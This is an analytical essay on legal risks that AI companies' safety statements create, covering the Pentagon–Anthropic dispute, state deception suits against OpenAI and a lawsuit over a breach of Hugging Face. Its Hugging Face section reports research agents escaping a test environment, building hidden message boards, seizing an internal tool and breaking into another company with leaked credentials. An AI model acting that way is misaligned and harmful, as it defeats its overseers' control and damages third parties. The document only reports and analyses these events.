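Months before Commerce objected that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak, the Pentagon punished the company for limiting how the military could use its models. Anthropic's terms for military users forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon accepted those terms when it gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025. That autumn, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two, arguing that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law did not address the surveillance AI made possible.

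On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

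The statute that Hegseth invoked defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary may sabotage" or otherwise subvert a national security system. The government's whole rationale came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Michael wrote that the risk "increased when Anthropic insisted on terms of service" that went beyond the law, and increased again when the company became hostile in the press. He thus cited Anthropic's safety limits as a reason for coercive action against it.

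Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the department had relied on two legal designations. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily sided with the company on 26 March and ruled for it on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic's speech, had denied it a fair process, and had no authority to ban contractors from dealing with it. Anthropic could not access, change or switch off a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. The day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating with Amodei and wrote that they were "very close". Lin concluded that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic", and listed as a fact that their actions had chilled speech.

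The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, refusing in April to suspend it while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference with military supplies during a conflict. On 25 September, the court upheld the designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform functions the military considered authorised (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Neomi Rao joined the opinion and Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation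 of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic said it might seek further review.

The rulings rest on different laws, so the second does not overturn the first. The judges also assessed the threat differently. Lin saw no sign that Anthropic would sabotage a model, whereas Katsas asked whether the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would build its known objections into one. On Katsas's reasoning, a company that publicly refuses certain uses gives officials grounds to distrust its future models, which makes it easier to designate than a company that holds the same views but never stated them. CCIA, a trade association, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision leaves contractors less certain about what counts as a supply chain risk.

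### Whether the warnings brought on the order

Yann LeCun, Meta's former head of AI research, blamed the June order on Amodei's "ridiculous fear mongering" and wrote, "One reaps what one sows." Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought Anthropic had invited far-reaching controls, but he also criticised the order for politicising AI. Both were outside the government, so although they knew Amodei's warnings came before the order, they could not see how officials had reached their decision.

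Sacks came closer to citing Anthropic's warnings as grounds for the order. The day after it was issued, he argued that Anthropic had promoted Mythos as a "cyberweapon" that needed regulation and so could hardly call a bypass of its safeguards minor (Newswav's *US Govt's export controls on Anthropic tied to safety fix*). But he was answering Anthropic's defence, and the reasons he gave for the order itself were the bypass and Amodei's alleged refusal to act on it. Reuters and Bloomberg both obtained the letter, and neither reported that it relied on Anthropic's statements.

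Commerce also had little need for admissions. They help an agency that must prove its case, but an "is informed" letter requires no hearing or published finding, and the government also had its own access to the models. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that, when pressed, he attributed such assessments to CAISI and confirmed that there had been no interagency review. He did not explain how the evaluation differed from the tests before the launch.

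Anthropic's warnings may still have made officials more ready to treat Amazon's report as an emergency. A bypass of Fable's safeguards was alarming only if the abilities they restricted were dangerous, and Anthropic had been telling officials since April that they were. It had also worked with the administration on the approach behind the June executive order, and several sources told Fox Business that officials had described Fable as that order's first test case. But a model with these abilities would probably have worried security agencies even if Anthropic had said nothing, so it is hard to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the model itself.

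Another possible explanation is that the government was punishing Anthropic over its feud with the Pentagon. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had reaffirmed its designation only days before the order. After the order, Hegseth boasted of having thrown Anthropic out of the building and wrote, "Every passing day proves why that was the right move" (Fortune, 2026). The government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities. However, Commerce, not the Pentagon, issued the order, and it lifted the controls within three weeks. If the person close to Anthropic was right that the government had approved Fable's launch, the government more likely acted out of sudden alarm, perhaps made worse by existing mistrust, than from a plan to punish the company.

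OpenAI's case is a partial comparison. In late June, the government asked it to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, and OpenAI agreed (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). This suggests that officials wanted control over powerful cyber models whoever made them, and compelled a company only after a request had failed. But OpenAI had just watched Anthropic lose both of its best models, so it is unclear whether it would have agreed without that example. OpenAI was also able to release Astra after declaring it Critical, so announcing a danger does not always lead to a ban.

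Public evidence best supports the explanation that Amazon's report and the failed calls triggered the order. Anthropic's warnings probably helped officials justify it afterwards and may have made them quicker to act, but there is no public evidence that Commerce would have held back without them. Commerce's risk assessment, Amazon's full report or notes of the calls could change that judgement, for instance by showing that officials relied on Anthropic's descriptions of Mythos instead of their own tests. Even with those documents, one case could not establish how often candour leads to coercion. The order does show that the government can take a commercial model offline within hours through a private letter, on a legal theory that no court had approved.

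The settlement is the clearest example in the case of commitments becoming grounds for intervention. Commerce can now cite a breach of Anthropic's promises to the government as a reason to restore the controls, which makes those promises conditions for keeping its models on the market. Kessler extended the threat to other companies when he told Congress that they now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary review process. Anthropic has also promised to report malicious activity and significant bypasses, and a bypass set off the first order. Reporting another one could give Commerce grounds for a second order, but hiding it would break the agreement that ended the first.

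## Lawsuits that treat safety statements as deception

Anthropic made its promises to the Commerce Department in a negotiated settlement. Consumer protection law can bind a company that has negotiated with no one, because a false statement on its website may be enough to make it liable. Eleven states sued OpenAI on this theory between June and November 2026. Their complaints are only allegations, and no court had reached a judgment in any of the suits by early December. Older cases about privacy policies, a hacked software company and Nike's factories are the best guide to how the suits might end.

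### The test for deception

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company's claim, omission or practice must be likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances. It must also be material, meaning likely to affect what people buy or how they use it. The FTC does not have to prove that the company intended to deceive or that anyone suffered harm.

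Most states have similar laws. *Complaint* (Florida Attorney General's Office, 2026), which opened the first state suit against OpenAI, quotes a nearly identical test from the Florida Supreme Court.

An AI company that promises four weeks of outside testing but allows only one has made a misleading claim about its practices. It is harder to show that the claim was material, since few people read a safety framework before choosing a chatbot. The FTC presumes that express claims are material and regards safety as something reasonable consumers care about, but a company could answer that its customers never saw the document. Materiality would be easier to prove for a hospital that compared several companies' frameworks before buying than for a student using a free chatbot.

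### Privacy policies that no law required

In the 1990s, no general American law required websites to have privacy policies, but GeoCities, which hosted personal home pages, chose to have one. It told new members that it would not share optional details, such as their income and education, without their permission. In 1998, the FTC alleged that GeoCities had given these details to outside companies, which used them for advertising. GeoCities settled without admitting wrongdoing. The settlement required it to post a clear privacy notice, which had until then been voluntary.

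Later cases extended the idea. In 2001, the drug maker Eli Lilly accidentally revealed the email addresses of 669 people who had signed up for reminders, many of them about taking Prozac. The FTC argued that Lilly's promise of confidentiality implied reasonable precautions, which the company had not taken. In 2002, the FTC accused Microsoft of overstating the security of its Passport login service, without alleging that anyone had broken in. By the same reasoning, a regulator could challenge a false claim about a model's safeguards before the model harmed anyone.

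A company that rewrites a promise can still be held to the old version. Gateway Learning, which sold the Hooked on Phonics reading course, promised not to rent out customers' information, rented it out, and then rewrote its policy to allow this. In 2004, the FTC alleged that applying the new policy to information collected under the old one was unfair. Gateway settled and gave up the $4,608 it had earned from the rentals. An AI company that openly weakens its safety framework for future models faces less legal risk, because its customers have usually not given it anything in reliance on the old version.

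All four companies settled, as nearly all companies in FTC privacy cases have done. The legal scholars Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog found in 2014 that lawyers study these settlements much as they study court decisions. But a settlement shows only what the FTC was willing to allege and what the company would accept to avoid a trial. Courts have given the FTC's approach a little support. In 2014, a federal judge in New Jersey refused to dismiss the FTC's claim that the Wyndham hotel group had overstated its data security in its privacy policy. Wyndham later settled too, so no court decided whether the claim was true.

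A first violation of section 5 usually brings an order to stop, without a fine. Breaking that order can be very expensive. In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over its alleged breach of an earlier privacy settlement. State laws often allow fines for a first violation, and small fines can add up. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, based on $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. A state could therefore win more under an old consumer law than under SB 53's ban on misleading statements, even though SB 53 has a much higher maximum penalty per violation.

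### Why vague assurances usually escape

Courts don't treat a claim as deceptive if it is so vague or exaggerated that no reasonable person would rely on it. They call such claims puffery. In 2000, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza." was puffery when it stood alone, because nobody could measure whether it was true.

Aspirational wording can protect a company from claims that its statements about its own conduct were deceptive. After Hewlett-Packard's chief executive broke the company's ethics code, investors argued that the published code had misled them. In 2017, the federal appeals court that covers California ruled against them, calling the code "inherently aspirational". Much of the wording in AI safety frameworks is also aspirational, such as Google DeepMind's statement that it will "aim to" share information about serious risks with governments.

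Context can turn a boast into a factual claim. In 2015, a federal judge in San Francisco let taxi companies sue Uber over phrases such as "the safest rides on the road". The words sound like puffery on their own, but Uber had used them while comparing its background checks with those for taxi drivers, so a reasonable customer might have concluded that Uber's rides were measurably safer.

The examples below are illustrative, and a court would look at the context of each.

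| Statement | What a plaintiff would have to show | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| "Safety is core to our mission" | That the company did not really value safety | Probably puffery |
| "We aim to test new models thoroughly" | That the company had no such aim | Hard to prove |
| "We test every model before release" | That one model went untested | Can support a claim |
| "Two outside groups test every model for four weeks" | That one group was missing or one test was too short | Easiest to prove |

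Deception law thus gives companies the same reason to prefer vague wording that SB 53 does. Specific promises help companies sell, particularly to businesses that need evidence before they buy. But a company can give that evidence privately to a large customer while keeping its public statements general.

Deception law gives companies a reason to make fewer precise promises, but not to hide how dangerous a model is. It punishes companies for making their products or practices sound better than they are, so a company that admits its safeguards are weak gives a plaintiff no false assurance to sue over. The admission may even protect the company by correcting a more optimistic earlier statement.

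Better verification would make precise promises even riskier. In 2026, Illinois legislators passed a bill, SB 315, which requires outside audits of whether AI companies follow their own safety commitments, according to Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026). An audit that found a breach could also become evidence of deception, but a good audit would be a strong defence for a company that keeps its promises.

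### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026. The state quotes OpenAI's statement that safety is "core to our mission" and a social media post claiming that "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default". It alleges that ChatGPT encouraged suicide and self-harm, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan killings. It also accuses OpenAI of falsely claiming that ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing.

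Florida mentions OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, by name only once, in a passage about GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The state alleges that OpenAI tested the model for one week instead of the months it needed, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Florida says the framework required experts and outside auditors to evaluate high-risk systems extensively. OpenAI had rated GPT-4o a medium risk, so it could reply that this requirement did not apply.

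Another allegation concerns a promise that is much easier to check. OpenAI pledged 20% of its computing power to a team working on controlling highly capable AI. Florida alleges that the team received only 1% to 2%, mostly on old hardware, before OpenAI dissolved it. If those figures are right, OpenAI clearly broke its pledge, but the state would still have to show that the pledge mattered to people deciding whether to use ChatGPT.

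Parents may well have relied on the claim that ChatGPT helps keep teenagers safe, but OpenAI can argue that "helps keep" promises effort rather than a result. Florida would have its strongest case if it found a statement that was both precise and aimed at ordinary users, such as a description of a parental control that did not work as described.

Four of Florida's ten claims rely on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, and only one of those four is specifically about deception. The other three allege unfair or unconscionable practices, including the collection of children's data without parental consent. Florida also alleges negligence, gross negligence, defective design, failure to warn, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. It seeks damages, an order to stop the practices, and up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. Under Florida law, a violation is wilful if the company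 knew or should have known that its conduct was deceptive or unfair.

OpenAI's safety statements gave Florida an additional legal ground for its suit, but they probably did not cause it. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reports that Florida had opened a criminal investigation in April, after officials read the ChatGPT conversations of the man accused of the 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The state therefore had other reasons to act, and several of its claims would survive even if OpenAI had never advertised ChatGPT as safe.

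### The suits that followed

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found that the states shared lawyers and that their complaints had long passages in common. The complaints are therefore not independent findings. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) notes that seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, whereas 42 attorneys general took part in the 2023 litigation against Meta.

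The main accusation is again that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states accuse OpenAI of putting up a false front that included its broken pledge of computing power, its largely abandoned non-profit status, and the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that the states also accuse OpenAI of misleading people about its safety testing.

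The suits rest mainly on state consumer protection laws. Montana also relies on its privacy law, and Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want fines, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want courts to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can show they are aligned with human values. A court that finds deception can easily order a company to stop making a claim or to make it true. Restricting research would be a much larger step, and a judge might see little connection between such a restriction and what OpenAI told ChatGPT's users.

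OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" into ChatGPT, but conceded that "no system can be perfect". It pointed to its parental controls and a version of ChatGPT for teenagers, introduced in August. It also said that AI policy should cover the whole industry, "not just one company". These protections may reduce future harm and persuade a court that a broad injunction is unnecessary, but they do not show whether OpenAI's earlier claims were true when it made them.

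Texas sued OpenAI and Altman later that month, also under consumer protection law, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. California's November suit over the Hugging Face attack is closer to a dispute about a safety framework, because it concerns how OpenAI develops its models. The California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI assured the public it monitored experimental models closely and tested them in secure environments. The office claims that OpenAI instead missed or ignored signs of escape for weeks and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it.

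Assurances about monitoring and secure testing are more specific than a statement about a company's mission, and OpenAI's internal records could show whether they were true. The state may find it harder to prove that customers cared how OpenAI tested models they could not yet use. OpenAI responded that it has improved safety since the summer (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

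Even a trial may not settle whether a broken promise was deceptive. Elon Musk sued OpenAI over its alleged promise to remain a non-profit, and the case went to a three-week trial in 2026. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, so the court dismissed the claims without deciding whether OpenAI had misled him.

### SolarWinds and the security page on its website

A statement written for customers can also mislead investors. To prove fraud under the main federal rule, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must show that a company made a materially false statement in connection with the trading of its securities, and that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. This is a higher standard than section 5 of the FTC Act sets.

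SolarWinds, a Texas company, sold software for managing computer networks. In December 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had hidden malicious code in its updates, which as many as 18,000 customers had installed. The SEC sued the company and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, in October 2023. The SEC's central evidence was a "Security Statement" on the company's website, in which SolarWinds assured customers that it enforced strong passwords and limited employees' access to sensitive systems.

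The SEC compared these assurances with what employees had written privately. According to one internal presentation from 2018, the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state". The SEC also alleged that many employees had far more access than they needed and that one password was "solarwinds123". The internal documents suggested both that the public statement was false and that Brown knew it.

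On 18 July 2024, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the federal court in Manhattan allowed the fraud claim over the Security Statement to proceed. He dismissed most of the rest of the case, holding that the company's press releases, blog posts and podcasts about its commitment to security were puffery and that the risk warnings in its SEC filings were adequate. He thus drew the same distinction between specific and general claims that courts draw in consumer cases.

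At that stage, the judge had to assume that the SEC's allegations were true, so his ruling did not establish that SolarWinds had committed fraud. He accepted the SEC's legal theory, but his ruling does not bind other judges. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025 and can't bring it again. It said that its decision did not necessarily reflect its position on other cases, and it is now unclear how often the agency will use the theory.

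A lawsuit could treat an AI company's framework like SolarWinds's Security Statement, and its safety researchers' messages like the presentation. If a researcher writes that the promised tests are inadequate, the company can improve the tests, correct its public claims, or discourage staff from putting such doubts in writing. Security professionals who supported SolarWinds in court warned that the SEC's approach would encourage the last response. This was a prediction from people who feared liability, but the incentive is real. The public would not directly see that staff had become less candid, but the company could become slower to notice its own mistakes.

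New disclosure laws create more statements for investors to compare. The law firm Cooley (2026) warns of a "dual misrepresentation risk" when a company's legally required AI reports differ from its marketing or its statements to investors. Anthropic, which filed in 2026 to sell shares to the public, must keep all of these consistent. Federal law protects many cautiously worded predictions by listed companies from private suits, but this protection does not cover statements made in connection with a company's initial public offering.

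In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue a company under the main antifraud rule for leaving out a fact if the omission doesn't make any of its other statements misleading. A company that publishes only part of a test result may therefore face more legal risk than one that publishes nothing, unless another law requires it to report.

### Nike stops reporting, then starts again

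In the 1990s, journalists and campaigners accused Nike of using factories that mistreated and underpaid workers. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers and university officials, saying among other things that its suppliers obeyed local wage laws and protected workers from abuse. Marc Kasky, a San Francisco activist, sued Nike in 1998 under California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL) and its false advertising law. He argued that these statements were false, relying partly on a leaked audit that Nike had commissioned.

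Nike replied that it was taking part in a public debate, which the First Amendment protects even when a speaker gets facts wrong. Commercial speech, such as advertising, has less protection, and a state may punish it if it is misleading. In 2002, the California Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that Nike's statements could count as commercial speech. The court considered whether the speaker was in business, whether the audience included customers or people who might influence them, and whether the message made factual claims about the company's own products or operations.

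Most statements in an AI safety framework would probably meet this test if the company uses the framework to win customers. A chief executive who argues in a newspaper that AI could endanger humanity has a better claim to full protection, because the argument concerns a public question and not only the company's own practices. The distinction is hard to draw when the same article says the company has its models under control.

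The California court did not decide whether Nike had lied. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear Nike's appeal but dismissed it in June 2003 without ruling on the main question, which left the California decision in place. Nike settled that September, before any trial on whether its statements were true. It agreed to put $1.5 million into programmes for factory workers, mostly through the Fair Labor Association, a monitoring group.

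Nike published its first corporate responsibility report in 2001. After the California ruling, it said that because of the lawsuit it would not publish a report for 2002 and would limit its public appearances and media interviews in California. Nike also had a tactical reason to make these cutbacks visible, since it was telling the Supreme Court that the ruling chilled speech. But it did not publish another full report until April 2005, long after the settlement had removed that reason.

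By then, the legal risk had fallen. In November 2004, California voters approved Proposition 64, which allows private parties to sue under the UCL only if they have lost money or property. Kasky had not claimed any such loss. The same requirement applies to *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI brought against five AI developers. The state's Attorney General is exempt from it. The timing is consistent with a chilling effect that eased as private suits became harder to bring, though Nike may also have needed the time to collect better data.

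In its 2005 report, Nike named more than 700 factories that made its products and acknowledged finding abusive treatment in more than a quarter of its South Asian plants. This was more candid than its statements in the 1990s, when Kasky accused it of denying such problems.

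## Lawsuits that use a company's warnings and internal rules against it

Plaintiffs can use an AI company's warnings to show that it knew of a danger. In 2005, Nike admitted that it had found abuse in its suppliers' plants. The admission was true, so it could not have supported a deception claim, but a worker hurt in one of those plants might still have quoted it as evidence that Nike knew of the danger.

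Private plaintiffs filed three such suits between September and November 2026. One concerns the Hugging Face attack, another seeks to halt frontier AI development, and the third claims that public support for slowing AI down amounts to an illegal agreement. By early December, none had produced a reported ruling on the merits.

### How a candid statement becomes evidence

Courts usually exclude hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof that it is true, but they make an exception for statements by the opposing party. Lawyers call these statements admissions, even if the speaker didn't confess to anything. If a company announces that its model can break into well-defended systems, a plaintiff suing the company can offer the announcement as proof that the model can do so.

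In federal court, what employees say about their own work generally counts as the company's statement, however junior they are. California's rule is narrower and mostly covers people with authority to speak for the company. A California court might therefore not accept a junior researcher's message that a test environment is insecure as proof that it was. But the plaintiff could still use the message to show that the managers who read it had been warned, because that doesn't depend on whether the researcher was right.

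Warnings matter most in negligence cases, where a plaintiff must show that the company failed to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. The California Attorney General's Office, for example, calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable" and notes that OpenAI has warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. Such general warnings add little evidence of foreseeability, since many outsiders had said the same. A company's finding that one of its models had escaped a particular test environment would be much stronger evidence.

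OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by arguing that it targets a problem faced by "every major AI lab", according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That argument may make OpenAI's precautions look normal for the industry, but it also helps the state argue that the company could have foreseen the harm.

A company's documents can also help to show how much care was reasonable. In a 1947 case about a runaway barge, Judge Learned Hand suggested that leaving out a precaution is negligent if

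*B* < *P* × *L*.

Here *B* is the cost of the precaution, *P* is the reduction in the probability of an accident, and *L* is the loss the accident would cause. Suppose a company's own analysis estimates that a safer test environment would cost $2 million and cut the chance of a $500 million accident by one percentage point. The expected benefit is $5 million, which suggests that the company should have paid for it. Juries seldom do this arithmetic, but the analysis would make the company's choice not to pay hard to defend. Without the analysis, the plaintiff would need experts to estimate the same quantities.

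A company's knowledge of a danger can also increase the damages it owes. In 1981, a California appeals court upheld $3.5 million in punitive damages against Ford over a fire in a Pinto, relying partly on Ford's crash tests, which had shown that the fuel tank was weak. California allows punitive damages for conscious disregard of other people's safety, but a company owes them only if a senior person was involved. Warnings from chief executives are therefore especially useful to plaintiffs seeking them.

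Companies also take a legal risk by staying silent. Manufacturers can be liable for failing to warn of dangers they know about, and plaintiffs can demand internal documents once a suit is under way. A company whose staff discussed a danger but never disclosed it may look worse to a jury than one that published it.

### When a company breaks its own rules

Most American courts let a jury see a company's internal safety rules but do not treat them as the legal standard of care. Whether a company followed its own rules therefore does not by itself determine whether it was negligent.

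Some older decisions excluded companies' internal rules as evidence. In 1898, the Minnesota Supreme Court would not let a plaintiff use a streetcar company's rules to prove negligence. It reasoned that otherwise, the more careful a business was in making rules to protect others, the worse its legal position would be. Virginia's courts have long taken a similar view. The same concern applies to AI companies that adopt strict safety frameworks.

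The California Supreme Court took the opposite view in 1968, in a case about a collision with a Los Angeles police car. It held that the police department's own driving rules were relevant evidence, partly because an organisation that adopts a safety rule has judged that it can follow the rule and still do its work. The same reasoning fits AI frameworks, because a company that has promised to test every model for a certain ability can hardly argue later that the test was impractical.

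New York's highest court took a middle position in a 2005 case against the Metropolitan Opera, holding that breaking an internal rule is not evidence of negligence if the rule demands more than ordinary care. An AI company could argue that its framework is stricter than the law requires. That argument weakens as more companies adopt the same safeguard, because common industry practice is evidence of what ordinary care involves.

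California's SB 53 may make it harder for companies to rely on the distinction between private rules and law. The Minnesota court contrasted a company's own rules with statutes and city ordinances, which bind everyone. A large developer writes its own framework, but SB 53 makes it unlawful for the developer to breach it. California courts presume negligence when someone breaks a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. A person injured by an AI model could argue that this presumption applies when a developer breaches its framework. The developer could reply that the legislature required it to follow its framework but never approved the contents as a standard of care. No court appears to have decided the question.

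### Promises that other people rely on

A company can also take on a legal duty by starting to protect people and then doing it badly. In 1930, a federal appeals court upheld a verdict for a truck passenger whom an Erie Railroad train had hit at a crossing. The railroad had chosen to keep a watchman there, and the passenger knew it. When the watchman gave no warning, the passenger could reasonably assume the track was clear. The railroad could have ended the practice, but only after giving reasonable notice to people who relied on it.

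AI companies' promises to the general public seldom create reliance this clear, because few people read a safety framework to decide how to protect themselves. The case would be stronger if a company promised to tell a hospital's software supplier about serious flaws its model had found, and the supplier stopped looking for them itself because of that promise. Even then, the usual rule covers physical injury and property damage, and many cyberattacks cause only financial loss.

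Under this doctrine, a company that quietly ends a safeguard may be liable to people who still counted on it. Announcing the change lowers that risk because it gives people a chance to adjust.

### Later repairs and the reports that explain them

If a company takes a precaution that would have made an earlier accident less likely, Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using the precaution to prove negligence, a defective product or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear that a jury would treat a repair as an admission of fault.

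The rule has exceptions under which a plaintiff may use the repair to challenge a witness's truthfulness, or to show that a precaution was possible if the company disputes that. For example, if an AI company testified that nobody could have built a more secure test environment, the plaintiff could show the jury that the company built one a month later.

California has a similar rule, but in 1974 its Supreme Court declined to apply it to strict liability claims over defective products. The judges doubted that a mass manufacturer would risk more accidents and lawsuits by leaving a dangerous product unrepaired just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. Congress and the federal courts were less sure of this, and since 1997 the federal rule has expressly covered product defects.

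Neither rule gives a company much protection for being candid. Many federal courts keep a repair from being used as evidence of negligence, but not the investigation that led to it. A company that publishes an honest account of what went wrong could therefore give a plaintiff evidence that the repair alone would not.

### The suit over Hugging Face

On 26 August 2026, OpenAI published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, and METR published its independent report. On 29 September, the legal nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Much of LASST's account comes from those two reports, as Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) notes.

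LASST alleges that OpenAI was testing a research model's hacking skills without the classifiers that normally block dangerous cyber activity. The agents were supposed to connect to the internet only through an internal copy of Artifactory, a software tool. They turned the tool into a hidden message board, used a flaw in it to reach the internet by 26 May, and seized administrator control of it on 26 June. OpenAI took the tool offline on 5 July but resumed the tests two days later, and the agents soon built another message board.

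On 10 and 11 July, agents used leaked credentials to request private data from Hugging Face. They then uploaded a malicious dataset that made Hugging Face's servers expose more secrets. In under 13 hours, they went from running code in one small part of the system to controlling several groups of servers.

LASST claims that this broke California's computer crime law, which forbids accessing a computer, or causing it to be accessed, "knowingly and without permission." The main difficulty is showing that OpenAI acted "knowingly", because the state's complaint records OpenAI's claim that it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it. LASST argues that OpenAI already knew its agents were running out of control without proper safeguards, according to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*. The shutdown on 5 July supports this, because it suggests that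 someone at OpenAI knew about the compromised tool. But OpenAI could have known that agents had misused an internal tool without knowing that they would break into another company. The rule on later repairs would not keep evidence of the shutdown out of court, because the shutdown happened before the attack.

LASST also quotes the agents' reasoning, in which some called what they were doing "out of scope and unethical" and another called the plan "clearly infrastructure hacking". No OpenAI employee wrote these statements, so they are not the company's admissions in the ordinary sense. Courts often admit machine records without applying the hearsay rule, which concerns statements by people, but they have had little chance to decide how to treat an AI agent's reasoning. Even if a judge admits it, the reasoning does not show what anyone at OpenAI knew at the time.

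A California law in force since January prevents a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", but OpenAI can still dispute whether it foresaw the harm. The law also may not apply here, because it refers to harm "to the plaintiff" and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not LASST.

LASST therefore needs to show its own injury. The computer crime law lets the owners of affected computers and data sue, but Hugging Face has not done so. LASST instead relies on the UCL, which lets plaintiffs base a claim on breaches of other laws if they have lost money or property. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators and the public about the attack. In a 2023 case that California doctors brought against the insurer Aetna, the state's Supreme Court accepted diverted staff time as a loss, provided the organisation was responding to a threat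 to its mission and not preparing for litigation. OpenAI may argue that LASST, an organisation that brings lawsuits, gave the briefings to prepare for this one.

A private plaintiff could try to use SB 53 in the same way. Only the Attorney General can seek the act's penalties, but California courts have allowed UCL claims based on laws that private parties could not enforce directly. The plaintiff would still have to show that it lost money because a company violated its framework or made a misleading safety statement. A court might also decide that the legislature wanted only the Attorney General to enforce the act.

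LASST wants a court order forbidding OpenAI to access other people's computers without permission, directly or through its agents. It is not seeking damages. A judge could grant the order without deciding how anyone should build AI, but the order would largely repeat what the law already requires. OpenAI called the attack "a serious incident" and said it had taken steps in response, but called the suit "completely without merit".

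### The suit to stop frontier development

On 12 November, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and The Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in the same San Francisco court, asking for something much larger. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. LASST's founder and its outside law firm also represent these nonprofits, so the two suits do not reflect independent judgements about the law.

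The nonprofits rely on the UCL and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with public health or the use of property. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that they call unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves recursively, with each generation helping to build the next;
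- building artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them;
- releasing models powerful enough to cause a catastrophe;
- releasing models that break into outsiders' computers;
- releasing models that their developers may be unable to contain.

The complaint begins with the Hugging Face attack and other incidents in which AI agents acted without human control. It then cites the companies' own warnings rather than broken promises from their safety frameworks. In 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Dario Amodei put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. Elon Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", and a Google DeepMind paper discusses harms that could "permanently destroy humanity".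 The nonprofits write that the companies are, unfortunately, "not wrong" about these dangers.

These statements vary in value as evidence. Altman made the 2015 statement in February, before OpenAI existed, so a court might not treat it as OpenAI's admission, though it could still show what Altman believed. Amodei's 25% figure describes the future of AI as a whole, not the danger from Anthropic's models or from leaving out a particular safeguard, so it cannot serve as *P* in Hand's formula.

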